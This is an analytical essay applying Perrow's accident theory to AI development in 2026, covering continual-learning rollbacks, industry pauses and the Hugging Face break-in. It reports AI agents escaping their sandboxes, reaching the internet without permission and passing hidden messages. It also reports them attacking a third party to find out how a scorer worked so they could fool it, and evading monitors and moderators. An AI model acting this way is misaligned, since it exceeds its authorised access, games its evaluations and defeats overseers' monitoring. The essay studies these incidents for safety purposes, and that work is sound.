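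Another idea is to check a model's internal mechanisms after each update, which the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative compares to checking whether a car's brakes are still connected. Ruellan and Benavides-Prado's results show the risk of relying on a single mechanism. They measured how far training changed the direction of a pattern of activity associated with refusal in Mistral, using a similarity score where 1 means no change. The score fell to 0.74 after ordinary training and to 0.72 after training with a simpler form of replay. Yet the model given ordinary training complied with about 70 per cent of harmful requests, and the one trained with replay complied with only 1 per cent. An alarm based on this score would barely have distinguished the two models, though checking several mechanisms might work better.

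### What can a rollback restore?

Rolling back a frozen model restores a version that has already been tested and used. With a model that keeps learning, the developer has to choose how far back to go. Returning to the original release restores a tested version but erases everything the model has learned since. Restoring a copy from last week keeps most of that learning, but that copy may never have been fully evaluated. If the model became less safe gradually, there may also be no clear point at which it stopped being safe.

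Stored memory should be easier to repair than weights. According to the Oxford account, a developer can delete a harmful document, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. But in the memory experiments, Zhao and colleagues found that retrieving more records made a model less safe even though each record was harmless, so there may be no single document to delete.

Summaries can also retain information after its source is deleted. In one case described by Al-Tawaha and colleagues, an assistant read in two emails that one employee would receive £15,000 in severance pay and another £25,000. It summarised this as a range for European staff and later told a third employee to expect £20,000. Deleting the emails would have left the summary in place. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) proposes measuring how far a memory has drifted from a preserved reference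 record. A developer who keeps the originals could also rebuild the memory from them, but would have to store more private information for longer.

A model that keeps learning may not have a single version to roll back to. Wilf-Townsend points out that if a system learns separately for each user, there will be at least as many models as users. Suppose a million users each have 100 megabytes of personal weights. Keeping daily copies for 30 days would take 3 million gigabytes of storage, which a large company could afford. If each user had a separate 50-gigabyte model, the copies would take 500 times as much storage.

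Even with enough storage, the developer would need to know which users' models had gone wrong and when. Returning everyone to the same date would erase good learning for most users, and might restore some users to a version that had already gone wrong. Finding the right date for each user could require continuous individual monitoring, which Wilf-Townsend expects to raise privacy concerns. If the personal weights are stored on users' computers, the developer may not be able to restore them.

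As with Cursor's checkpoints, a rollback doesn't undo what the system has already done or stop it from learning the same fault again. Notes that one instance wrote to a shared memory also stay there unless someone removes them.

### How to keep a buffer

Developers could let a system learn but delay the use of what it learns. Researchers have suggested several ways to do this, all with drawbacks.

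| Method | Where the time comes from | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Batched updates | The developer collects lessons and tests them together before use | Useful corrections arrive late |
| Limits on change | Learning stops when the system has moved too far from the tested version | The system learns less, and the developer needs a reliable measure of distance |
| Delayed promotion | An internal copy learns, and users get only tested snapshots | The company runs two systems, and the internal one can still do harm |
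| Re-evaluation triggers | A warning sign pauses learning until testers have looked | False alarms interrupt work, and missed signs give false confidence |

Batching delays good and bad lessons alike. If a developer collects lessons for a week and tests them for two days, each lesson reaches users between two and nine days after the system learned it. The tests can stop a harmful habit, but they also hold up a warning about a newly discovered security hole. Data used to update weights also gets older during the wait, as with Cursor's loop.

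But batching can restore the last-mover advantage. Subramani and Arike imagine a daily routine in which a model gets a little training in its intended character before it returns to users, so that safety training is again the last change before use. The replay experiment suggests that this could work, but that the developer would have to watch for excessive refusals.

A limit on how much a model may change can apply to its weights or its outputs. *Continual Safety Alignment via Gradient-Based Sample Selection* (2026) draws on earlier work that describes "safety basins", ranges of weights within which a model stays safe, with a sudden collapse in safety at the edge. A model's weights could therefore change a lot without harm, and one more small change could remove its safeguards. A developer would have to set the limit well inside the edge without knowing where the edge is. The fine-tuning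 experiments found more gradual declines, which would make limits easier to set. In a variant from *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, the learning model answers until its output differs too much from that of the tested checkpoint, and then the checkpoint answers instead. This limits the damage but also discards new learning where it differs most from the old.

Subramani and Arike think it somewhat unlikely that companies will give the public models whose weights can change without limit. They expect companies to keep such models mostly internal and to release snapshots about as often as they can evaluate them. The public would then still use frozen models. But employees and selected partners would use the changing version, and the Hugging Face break-in shows that a model can do serious damage before release. Subramani and Arike also expect open-source developers to release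 models whose weights can change without limit. If those models turn out to be much more capable, other companies may feel pressure to do the same.

They would prefer agents to store what they learn as ordinary text, which people can read, edit and delete. That makes a rollback simpler and gives monitors more to inspect, though some researchers doubt that text alone can support open-ended learning. Readable memory helps only if somebody reads it. Al-Tawaha and colleagues tested agents that kept their memories in plain text files and had access to test passwords. As the files filled with routine notes about unrelated work, the agents exposed the passwords more often, and none flagged the problem.

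## When developers needed to stop in 2026, could they?

Batching updates or holding a model back for tests works only if the developer can stop. Perrow's first mark of tight coupling is that delay is impossible. Whether AI developers could delay was tested between July and November 2026, when OpenAI and Anthropic interrupted or postponed parts of their work, in most cases after their models had entered computer systems without permission.

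### What the companies stopped

In July, after its models had broken into Hugging Face, OpenAI stopped frontier models from running in its research clusters if they could execute code or use tools with internet access. It then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume. By 18 August it had also paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and was holding back its largest planned run, according to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Part of the reason was Astra, a model not involved in the break-in. OpenAI had written on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out that Astra had critical abilities in computer security. Its Preparedness Framework had committed it to pausing development at that level. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two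 weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI had never before paused any development over safety.

Anthropic disclosed on 30 July that Claude models had gained unauthorised access to real computer systems in three incidents. It then suspended outside security tests of unreleased models for "several weeks" and moved about 150 product engineers to security work (CNA, *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents*). It also closed its riskiest reinforcement learning environments. Some were still closed at the end of August, pending a staff review or an update to an automatic monitor, according to a Russian news article (*Anthropic остановила кибериспытания Claude после несанкционированных действий моделей*, 2026).

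In September, a research model at OpenAI used a configuration error to get limited internet access, and the company stopped training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, and reinforcement learning and internal use resumed on 1 October, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Reuters reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests.

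Anthropic announced two more delays in November. It held back new frontier models from general release until its misuse filters improved, and it postponed pretraining of its next model. Press accounts sometimes merged the two. *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) describes a six-week release delay, but the six weeks apply to pretraining, which Anthropic moved from November to January (Mathur, *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*).

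| What stopped | How long | What continued | Condition for restarting |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July: research runs of frontier models with code or internet tools | Varied, with many Astra workloads still stopped on 18 August | Runs without such tools | Stronger isolation for each kind of work |
| OpenAI, August: reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for deployment | Two weeks | Smaller training runs and tests | Hardened research environments, wider monitoring |
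| OpenAI, August: its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Still on hold on 18 August, with no end date given | Smaller training runs and tests | More evidence of alignment, tests of the safeguards |
| Anthropic, August: outside security tests of unreleased models | Several weeks, over by 31 August | Internal tests, after a brief halt | New safeguards |
| Anthropic, August: high-risk training environments | Several weeks, longer for some | Training in other environments | Automatic blocking, and manual review for some |
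| OpenAI, September: training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | Work on less capable models | Repairs to weaknesses that OpenAI's own test attacks had found |
| OpenAI, September: release of GPT-6.1 Astra | Planned for October, still on hold in November | Release of GPT-6.1 Sol | Undisclosed |
| Anthropic, November: general release of new frontier models | No end date | Sale of existing models | Better filters against misuse |
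| Anthropic, November: pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January | Smaller research projects | Progress that satisfies Anthropic |

### Can training stop without damage?

A developer that interrupts training can resume from the last checkpoint and loses mainly money and time, while operators who interrupt a chemical reaction halfway may lose the batch. In an invented example, a company that rents 100,000 processors at $2 an hour each and can't use them for anything else would lose about $67 million in a 14-day pause (100,000 × $2 × 336 hours). OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", but it reported no damage to a model from the pause.

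Training is therefore loosely coupled by Perrow's first mark. OpenAI's two-week pause in August and 11-day pause in September are fairly good evidence, since the company stopped work already under way and later resumed it. Its largest run and Anthropic's pretraining are weaker evidence because both were planned runs, and postponing a start is easier than interrupting work in progress.

The companies could also stop one part of their work and keep the rest going. OpenAI moved safety and alignment research to its more secure environments first, so that it could resume before other work. Operators of a tightly coupled plant often can't do this, because each unit depends on the one before it. A partial pause can show that the parts are separable, though it may also show a lack of resolve.

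Stopping an agent is harder than stopping a training run. During reinforcement learning, current models run code and use tools, so a fault can affect the outside world in seconds. Under OpenAI's August rules, staff should get an alert within 30 minutes of the monitoring system detecting something worrying. For the most serious alerts, they are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm. That is a sensible default, but an agent that acts every ten seconds takes 360 actions in that hour, and a thousand such agents take 360,000.

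Anthropic's monitor reacts faster. When it detects an attempt to probe or escape a test environment, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Developers have to build this kind of protection in, and it covers only what the monitor can detect. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing cost of the monitored activity.

A model that evades the monitor can also avoid being stopped. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, found a weakness that agents at OpenAI could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). OpenAI said it had since patched every weakness that affected its production safeguards, but the two organisations had not verified this. Developers can delay training by weeks, but their ability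 to stop an agent within seconds depends on software that has already had weaknesses.

### Did the pauses come in time?

Most of the pauses followed harm. Slack had already been negative for the fault involved, so pausing could only prevent a repetition. OpenAI's restrictions on Astra are a partial exception, because test results prompted them. The clearest exception is Anthropic's delay of pretraining. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that no incident or specific concern lay behind it, and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety", as Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. The delay also came at a fairly convenient time for Anthropic, which had announced two new models, Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, on 9 November and completed a record stock market flotation ten days later. A company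 with new products and $81 billion in fresh capital can wait more easily than most, though this doesn't make the delay insincere.

A company may also be slow to recognise that it needs to stop, or slow to admit it. On 19 August, the day after OpenAI announced its pause, *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (Axios, 2026) reported Anthropic's view that its own guardrails prevented the kind of misbehaviour that might require a pause. Twelve days later Anthropic disclosed that it had stopped some training for several weeks. *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (Mills and Sabin, 2026) noted the contrast. Anthropic was describing changes it had made over the previous month, so some of its training may already have been on hold when it said a pause was unnecessary.

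The pauses were short, and commercial work went on. On 1 September, two weeks after announcing its pause, OpenAI was describing the safeguards it would use when it released Astra. It released GPT-6.1 Sol just after shelving GPT-6.1 Astra. A short pause can mean that engineers repaired the fault quickly or that the company couldn't sustain a longer one, so its length alone doesn't show how much slack there was.

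OpenAI used the 11 days in September to have teams of AI agents attack its own research environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws in open-source software and mistakes in OpenAI's settings, which let them escape their sandboxes, move between systems and reach the internet. One flaw was in Brotli, a widely used data compression program. Brotli's developers had fixed the cause in the source code in February, before anyone knew it was a security problem, but had not yet released a new version. The agents did not find a route to the internet that they could easily use while hiding from the monitors. Eleven days was enough time to find and repair serious security weaknesses, but hardly enough to change how the models tended to behave, for which Amodei thinks an extra year or two would be valuable.

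OpenAI also decided for itself when it was ready to resume training. It restarted on 1 October but did not announce this until 23 October, so the public could not question the restart for three weeks. The day before the announcement, METR and Redwood published the weaknesses they had found in a review earlier in the year. OpenAI may have fixed them before training resumed, but outsiders had no way to know.

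### How one company's schedule shortens another's

Companies that develop models separately can still be coupled through the market. Suppose a developer plans 56 days of tests and needs 49 days to find, understand and correct a fault, which leaves 7 days of slack. A competitor then releases a better model, and the developer brings its own launch forward by three weeks. Slack falls to minus 14 days, although the model, tests and staff have not changed. People involved in testing o3 attributed their short deadlines to competition.

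The same pressure means that developers who pause can lose ground to rivals. Leading American AI companies are often only a few months apart, and Chinese models are generally six to 12 months behind American ones, by Amodei's estimate. Six weeks is a substantial part of a lead that small. OpenAI said its September pause had a "real competitive cost" and that it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

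Anthropic had already changed its policy because of this problem. It had once committed to pausing training if a model's capabilities outgrew its safeguards, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026), but it dropped that pledge when it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The reasoning is that if only the careful companies stop, the careless ones take the lead, and the world may end up with the more dangerous model anyway.

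But the rule can keep everyone from stopping. Suppose three companies expect to finish equally risky models on 1 March, 1 April and 1 May, and each will pause only if it leads the others by two months. The first company leads by only one month and the other two are behind it, so none of them pauses. If the first paused alone for six weeks, it would finish in mid-April, behind the second. If all three paused for six weeks, their order and the gaps between them would stay the same. Each company's decision is reasonable given what the others decide, but all three miss the extra time that a joint pause would have given them.

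Anthropic delayed pretraining in November with rivals only months behind or ahead, so it acted more cautiously than this simple rule implies. But Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* notes that Amodei presented the company's voluntary measures as experiments, not permanent commitments. Anthropic could end them if a competitor pulled away.

Competition can also spread caution, which Amodei calls a "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in the practice. He admits that this works best for the leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, concludes that Anthropic induces its rivals to compete on both safety and speed. If Anthropic's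 safety standards are too low, as thezvi believes, its rivals gain little by matching them.

### Could companies agree on a pace?

In September, Amodei (2026) proposed pacing AI development in three steps in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Companies would first admit outside evaluators, then democratic governments and industry would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and finally the United States would seek agreement with China. He wrote that pacing means companies take enough time to align and safeguard their models, and outsiders confirm that they have. It doesn't mean halting training.

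He had thought a pause made little sense in 2023, because nobody would have known what to do with the time. Models then couldn't act coherently in the world or deceive anyone very well, so researchers had little to study. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can examine, so extra time would be more useful now.

Sam Altman had said in August that the whole field would have to coordinate on safety standards, but that OpenAI would "act unilaterally in the meantime", according to The Tribune's *OpenAI pauses frontier reinforcement learning*. In September he agreed with Amodei and promised to match Anthropic's commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security. A company can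 delay one model without an agreement, as Meta did, but that doesn't help a smaller or more anxious competitor that fears losing its customers if it waits.

The US government's response was mixed. President Trump rejected guardrails within days of the essay and later vowed never to "stifle" AI. But on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which the companies promised to work with outside auditors or evaluators. The accord is voluntary, nobody can enforce it in court, and it does not commit the companies to slowing down. Amodei had warned that some useful kinds of coordination were legally difficult and would need government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

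By the end of November both companies were asking for common rules. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out principles for a law on frontier AI. On the same day, OpenAI proposed that developers show they have adequate safeguards before they pass each of a series of capability thresholds. People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control* reports that shared standards would keep developers that put safety first from falling behind. In the three-company example, such standards would make all three companies wait.

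Amodei still calls a full pause "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first. Thezvi asks him whether he would want an indefinite pause if every relevant party joined it. If he would, the main obstacle is competition, which better coordination could remove. If he wouldn't, because he values the benefits of AI and believes companies can build it safely, then agreements of this kind will only slow development.

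### Which proposals would create time?

A compulsory check adds slack to development only if the company has to wait for the result, or if the check finds faults sooner than the company would have.

A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Some proposals would require one before a large training run. Amodei's version would have companies assess alignment, monitoring and security whenever they begin to train a new frontier model or use it internally. The assessment alone adds a step but not necessarily time, because staff can write it while engineers prepare the run. It creates time if a regulator can refuse permission, and Amodei would let regulators block training and internal use as well as releases.

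Assessing risk before training is difficult because there is no finished model to examine, so the evidence has to come from smaller runs, like those OpenAI made while its largest run was on hold. The assessment may also be a formality. Thezvi doubts that anyone could specify a risk report that xAI or Meta would find hard to game, and notes that Anthropic itself wrote one safety framework to comply with California's SB 53 and keeps a separate one as its own policy.

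Embedded evaluators work inside a company for months. Anthropic has given six METR employees office space, company computers and access to internal systems broadly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that they can publish their findings without approval, apart from limited redactions. Anthropic has not announced that they can stop a training run. Embedded evaluators add no days to the schedule, but they can find faults sooner. If they find a fault in 10 days when outsiders with a short access window would have needed 30, slack grows by 20 days. As with automated gates, the company can use up this gain by releasing earlier.

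In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic writes that evaluators should hold no equity in the company they examine. But as long as access is voluntary, evaluators still depend on the company's goodwill. Lawrence Chan, a former METR researcher, told Axios that they "have to stay on their good side", and he saw short test windows as a result of this. A law could remove this dependence. Amodei compares his proposal to banking, where public supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees.

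Audit laws would require government agencies or licensed firms to test frontier models for dangers in biology, computer security, loss of control and national security. Such a law adds time if the company can't release the model until the auditors finish. If it instead sets a deadline for the auditors, it may rush them, and evaluators already struggle to keep up. A minimum period, such as the 20 business days in the European Union's code, would protect careful evaluators. Without more evaluators, models would spend some of the added time waiting in a queue.

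Only a waiting period creates time directly. Anthropic will experiment with a 14-day wait between finishing a model that advances its capabilities and using it to help develop more powerful successors, according to IANS's *Anthropic delays next AI model for safety work*. Amodei wants a law to require an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, which an agency could extend. The imaginary developer's third model, described earlier, had a fault that took 60 days to find, understand and correct. A 14-day wait would be 46 days too short for that, a 60-day wait would be just long enough, and a 90-day wait would leave 30 days to spare.

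A wait can also reveal faults that nobody predicted, as the idle weeks in older development schedules could. But Amodei's wait would apply only to models much more capable than earlier ones, and only when they are used to develop their successors, with an exception for safety work. It would not protect employees who use the model for other tasks. A company might also avoid the wait by making many small improvements, none of which counts as a large advance.

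Capability thresholds could create more time than any fixed wait, since a company would have to stay below the threshold until its safeguards were ready. But capability is hard to measure. OpenAI suggests using perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, alongside other evaluations. Perplexity would be easy to compare between companies, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at long tasks without making it better at predicting text, so the other evaluations would matter a great deal. Amodei's essay gives no threshold values.

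Any compulsory wait also shortens the American lead if developers elsewhere don't wait. The lead over Chinese companies, at six to 12 months, would be gone after two to six waits of 60 to 90 days if each wait delayed American progress by its full length. Amodei proposes slowing Chinese developers too, through export controls on chips and limits on their remote access to data centres.

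## What would Perrow's theory predict, and how far can it be trusted?

A pause or a waiting period prevents an accident only if people would otherwise have run out of time. Perrow's theory is the best-known argument that this happens in some systems. It predicts that system accidents become more likely if an already complex system becomes more tightly coupled. It doesn't predict when an accident will happen or how much harm it will do.

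### Three predictions

Small failures constantly combine in a complex system, and people usually sort them out before they cause harm. How often they succeed depends on slack. Suppose ten faults arise in a year, and people would need 5 days to find, understand and correct the first, 10 days for the second, and so on up to 50 days for the tenth. If each fault takes 40 days to do harm, two of the ten get through. If each takes 20 days, six do, even though the developer has made no more mistakes and its staff are no slower. The first prediction is therefore that as slack shrinks, more faults will spread before anyone understands them.

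The second prediction is that improvised recovery will fail more often. A team with one day instead of a week has to act on its first guess, because it doesn't have time to try a repair, see that it removed only a symptom, and try another.

The third prediction is that the safeguards companies usually add next can create new problems, because each new monitor, filter or backup can interact with the parts already there. Going from ten components to twelve raises the number of possible pairs from 45 to 66. Most pairs never matter, but nobody can check them all. Dulac and colleagues cite the Fermi demonstration reactor in Michigan, where engineers had installed a piece of zirconium as an extra safety feature. In 1966 it broke off and stopped the flow of coolant, and part of the core melted.

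Safeguards can also lead people to take risks. Leveson and colleagues write that NASA launched Challenger in cold weather partly because each joint had a second seal in case the first failed. But the first seal's failure led the second to fail too.

### The organisational dilemma

Perrow did not think better management could solve the problem. According to SINTEF's account of his reasoning, work in a complex system keeps producing situations that no rule covers. Control has to be local, because the people closest to these situations need the freedom to use their own judgement and talk directly to one another. In a tightly coupled system, a disturbance spreads so fast that everyone has to respond at once and in coordination, which requires central command and rehearsed procedures. A system that is both complex and tightly coupled needs both kinds of control, and Perrow argued that no organisation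 can be centralised and decentralised at the same time.

A researcher at an AI company might notice that agents in a training run are leaving messages for one another. No procedure covers this, so she has to be free to investigate, call the security team and stop the run. But hundreds of other runs use the same servers. If the messages are dangerous, somebody needs the authority to stop all of these runs, including those whose teams see nothing wrong. If each team decides for itself, one may restart its run while another is still investigating, but if only the head of security can decide, the researcher has to wait while many other alerts are handled.

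Strict central control may also require harsh discipline and leave staff very little autonomy, according to SINTEF. A research company would find such control hard to impose because it depends on people trying things without being told to.

One part of the dilemma has a practical answer. On an aircraft carrier, even the lowest-ranking sailor can call off a landing. Leveson and colleagues point out that this works because calling off a landing is nearly always safe, so the sailor doesn't need to know what is happening elsewhere. Stopping a training run also rarely harms anybody, so a developer can let any employee stop one and let only a central group restart it.

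The answer doesn't cover every case. At busy airports, pilots who broke off a landing have come dangerously close to aircraft taking off from another runway. Similarly, an engineer who abruptly withdraws a model that hospitals rely on may remove one danger but create another.

SINTEF derives five remedies from the theory. The right-hand column applies them to AI development.

| Remedy, in order | What a developer might do |
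|---|---|
| 1. Make the system less complex | Give each test its own servers and logins |
| 2. Loosen the coupling | Leave time between a repair and the next run |
| 3. If it must stay complex, decentralise | Let researchers investigate and stop runs themselves |
| 4. If it must stay tightly coupled, centralise | Rehearse a shutdown that one team can order for the whole company |
| 5. If none of this works and a catastrophe is possible, abandon the system | Give up the dangerous method or product |

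The third and fourth remedies conflict, so a system that needs both has only the fifth left. Perrow drew that conclusion for nuclear weapons and large nuclear power stations. An AI developer could apply the fifth remedy on a smaller scale, for instance by giving up one way of testing or training and keeping the rest.

### The Hugging Face break-in

The best documented test of these predictions is the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a set of tasks that measures how well models exploit software flaws. Each agent worked in a sandbox that was supposed to isolate it from the internet and from other agents. The agents could obtain software packages through an internal service, and they escaped through it. The dates come from OpenAI's technical report and its shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026).

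| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | During training, an agent leaves a note for other agents in the package service |
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the service; around this time, an internal team sees notes and forbidden internet access |
| 27 June | A security alert leads staff to the agents' message board, but on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
| 4–6 July | The agents' heavy use makes the service crash; staff find that agents had gained administrator control, and repair it |
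| 7 July | Security tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access and build a new message board |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the attack |
| 19–20 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to its own agents |

Several conditions had to come together. The 898 tasks included 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved, some of which may have been impossible. Of the tasks the agents discussed on the board, 93 per cent were among these 198. Training had sometimes rewarded models for cheating and for probing the systems around them. The agents could see one another's traces in the package service, and OpenAI had switched off safeguards that it applies to its customers' models. Some Hugging Face users had left their login credentials exposed on the internet. OpenAI called this a "rare and unexpected confluence of events", which is close to Perrow's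 definition of a system accident.

The agents' reasons for attacking would also have been hard to predict. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents had already worked out how to produce the answers the test asked for. But they believed the automatic scorer would also check how they had obtained those answers, so they looked for ways to fool it and attacked Hugging Face mainly for clues to how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not make that check, so the attack did not improve their scores.

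The third prediction fits especially well. OpenAI had set up the package service partly to limit contact between its sandboxes and the public internet. The test was also a safety measure, because OpenAI uses such tests to decide which safeguards a model needs.

Some of the parts had not failed. The first message board did not depend on a security flaw, because the agents wrote to the service with a login that OpenAI had given them. Leveson and colleagues criticise Perrow for assuming that accidents begin with failures. They cite the Mars Polar Lander, a spacecraft that crashed because its software mistook a normal signal from the landing legs for a touchdown and shut off the engines. The legs, software and engines all worked as specified. Perrow's theory would describe AI accidents better if it included such interactions between working parts.

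The incident also shows coupling between stages of development. The model that drove the attack had trained during the weeks when agents could use the first board and reach the internet. OpenAI later found that serious forms of unauthorised communication had increased during one of the training runs behind that model. A weakness in the training environment probably shaped habits that reappeared when OpenAI tested the model. Clearing the board in July removed the old messages but did not change the model's weights.

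### Was there time to intervene?

Once the July attack was under way, nobody could have followed it by reading the messages. METR estimates that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files between the evening of 8 July and the end of 13 July, or roughly one every six seconds. More than 50 agents had joined within a few hours of the first message, and about 700 eventually took part in the attack.

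Agents regained internet access on 8 July, three days before the break-in began. OpenAI took 11 days from 8 July to notice anything suspicious and another day to trace it. That gives 3 − (11 + 1) = −9 days of slack, not counting time for repairs. On 17 July, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's own data.

From 26 May, OpenAI had 46 days before the attack on 11 July. An internal team had seen the messages and the internet access at about that time, so detection was quick. But the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. Speed can explain why nobody stopped the attack that day, but not why the warnings from May and June led to so little action.

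The repair of 5 and 6 July supports the second prediction, with a qualification. Staff fixed the faults they understood by removing the agents' administrator access and the shared login, and rebuilding the service happened to wipe the board. Two days later the agents were back on the internet by another route. The qualification is that the process was loosely coupled, although OpenAI ran it as if it were tightly coupled. Nothing forced OpenAI to resume testing on 7 July, and it could have kept the tests closed for a month and asked why agents were writing to one another.

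OpenAI says the monitoring it has since introduced would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That is much longer than the 30 minutes it now allows for checking serious alerts. But OpenAI made this estimate after studying how the agents had behaved, and it won't know in advance how agents will behave in the next incident.

The independent evidence covers the attack better than the warnings. METR and Redwood sent three people to OpenAI for a total of six days, and they focused on 7 to 13 July. They had so many long transcripts that they left much of the analysis to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. OpenAI is the main source for May and June. It had little reason to invent warnings it had missed, but it may have had reason to leave some out.

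### How do detection lags compare with release intervals?

OpenAI and Anthropic had been releasing models about every eight to ten weeks, so a fault that goes unnoticed for longer than that may also be in the next model.

| Incident | From | To | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, attack only | 11 July | 20 July, when OpenAI traced it | 9 days |
| Hugging Face, from the first message | 12 May | 20 July | 69 days |
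| Australian Medicare portal | 18 June | August, when the developer learned of it | 44–74 days |
| Anthropic's misconfigured tests | April | 30 July, when Anthropic disclosed them | At most 120 days |

The last figure is an upper limit, because Anthropic must have known about the incidents before it disclosed them. Even so, only the first lag in the table is clearly shorter than a release interval. The incident at the portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, may have gone unnoticed for longer than a typical release interval.

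The time between releases overstates how long developers have to fix faults like these, because they can do harm during training and tests. The next test may start within days, as it did in July.

Understanding a fault also takes longer than detecting it. According to The Decoder, METR acknowledges that fully investigating an agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months. Investigators would have to determine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour and whether the developer's remedies would work. OpenAI published its explanation of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 46 days after the attack began. That leaves 10 to 24 days of a typical release interval to apply the lessons to the next model.

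The other two cases are weaker evidence for Perrow. Engineers can anticipate and look for a test with the wrong settings, so Anthropic's incidents seem closer to component failures, although they also required a model that would break into real systems. The first of these incidents dates from April, so speed is unlikely to be the only reason Anthropic did not step in sooner. The dates in the Medicare case show that detection was slow, but not whether several failures interacted.

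Outsiders sometimes notice a problem before the developer does. Fortune (2026) describes agents, apparently from OpenAI, that were active on a German wiki. When the site's moderators began deleting the agents' pages in June, one agent posted a workaround on a backup page for the others to find. The activity stopped abruptly after the site received visits from addresses linked to OpenAI. The researchers who investigated took this as a sign that OpenAI's staff had found out and shut the agents down. The moderators had the discretion that Perrow recommends for complex systems, but only OpenAI could stop the agents.

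### Do dangerous industries have more accidents?

If Perrow is right, industries in the dangerous quarter of his chart should have more accidents than the rest. Leveson and colleagues argued that they do not. They pointed out that nobody had accidentally detonated a nuclear weapon in more than 60 years and that commercial aircraft rarely crash, while mining, which Perrow rated much lower, has always been dangerous. They also counted oil refineries and chemical plants as manufacturing, which Perrow placed in the safest quarter, and noted that many have high accident rates. But chemical plants support his theory, because he put them in the dangerous quarter.

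Perrow could reply that his chart concerns system accidents, which he expected to be rare, and that miners may die mostly in component failures. Sixty years is also a short time in which to judge nuclear weapons. If an accidental detonation happened on average once in 200 years, the chance of none in 60 years would be e^(−60/200), or 74 per cent. But this reply won't work for aviation, because airlines make millions of flights a year. He would have to argue that aircraft and air traffic control have become simpler or more loosely coupled, and show this from their design without using the accident record.

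The second objection is that Perrow considered how likely an accident is but not how much harm it could do. He noticed that bakeries transform materials, as chemical plants do, but are not dangerous, and he attributed this to their linear interactions. Leveson and colleagues reply that even a very complex bakery could not release much energy or poison, so they want to compare only systems with similar hazards. The same hurried schedule can produce a chatbot that flatters people and an agent that breaks into other companies' computers. Coupling may make a fault about equally likely to escape in both cases, but it doesn't determine which fault would do more harm.

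Leveson and Dulac also reject the conclusion that accidents are inevitable. They agree with Perrow that backups add complexity, but say he overlooked other ways to make systems safer. Engineers can remove a hazard, separate parts or simplify the design. They can also limit the damage from accidents whose causes they haven't foreseen, as shipbuilders do by providing lifeboats. After the attack, OpenAI removed the package service from the affected research environment. This protects against undiscovered flaws in the service, which adding another monitor might not have done.

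This is a good reply to Perrow's pessimism, but it doesn't refute his predictions. Leveson and her colleagues accept that complex systems are harder to test and to manage in a crisis, but disagree with Perrow about whether designers have to build them that way.

### Organisations that seem to escape the dilemma

Researchers on high reliability organisations favour the aircraft carrier as a counterexample to Perrow's theory. According to La Porte and Consolini, whose findings SINTEF reports, a carrier typically completes over 10,000 landings in a six-month deployment without an accident. Two aircraft touch only about once in 7,000 moves across the deck.

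They found that crew members had overlapping skills and tasks, watched one another's work and corrected mistakes at once. When the deck got busy, authority passed informally from the highest-ranking people to the most competent. Karl Weick argued that a shared culture can substitute for central control, because people who have absorbed the same stories and priorities will act consistently without waiting for orders.

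An organisation can also alternate between the two forms. SINTEF describes a successful Second World War commando unit in which everyone helped plan a mission, but the commanding officer made all the decisions once it began. An AI company could similarly debate risks openly in normal times and obey a single incident commander in an emergency. But somebody has to recognise that the emergency has begun, and on 27 June OpenAI's on-call staff saw no need to stop the test.

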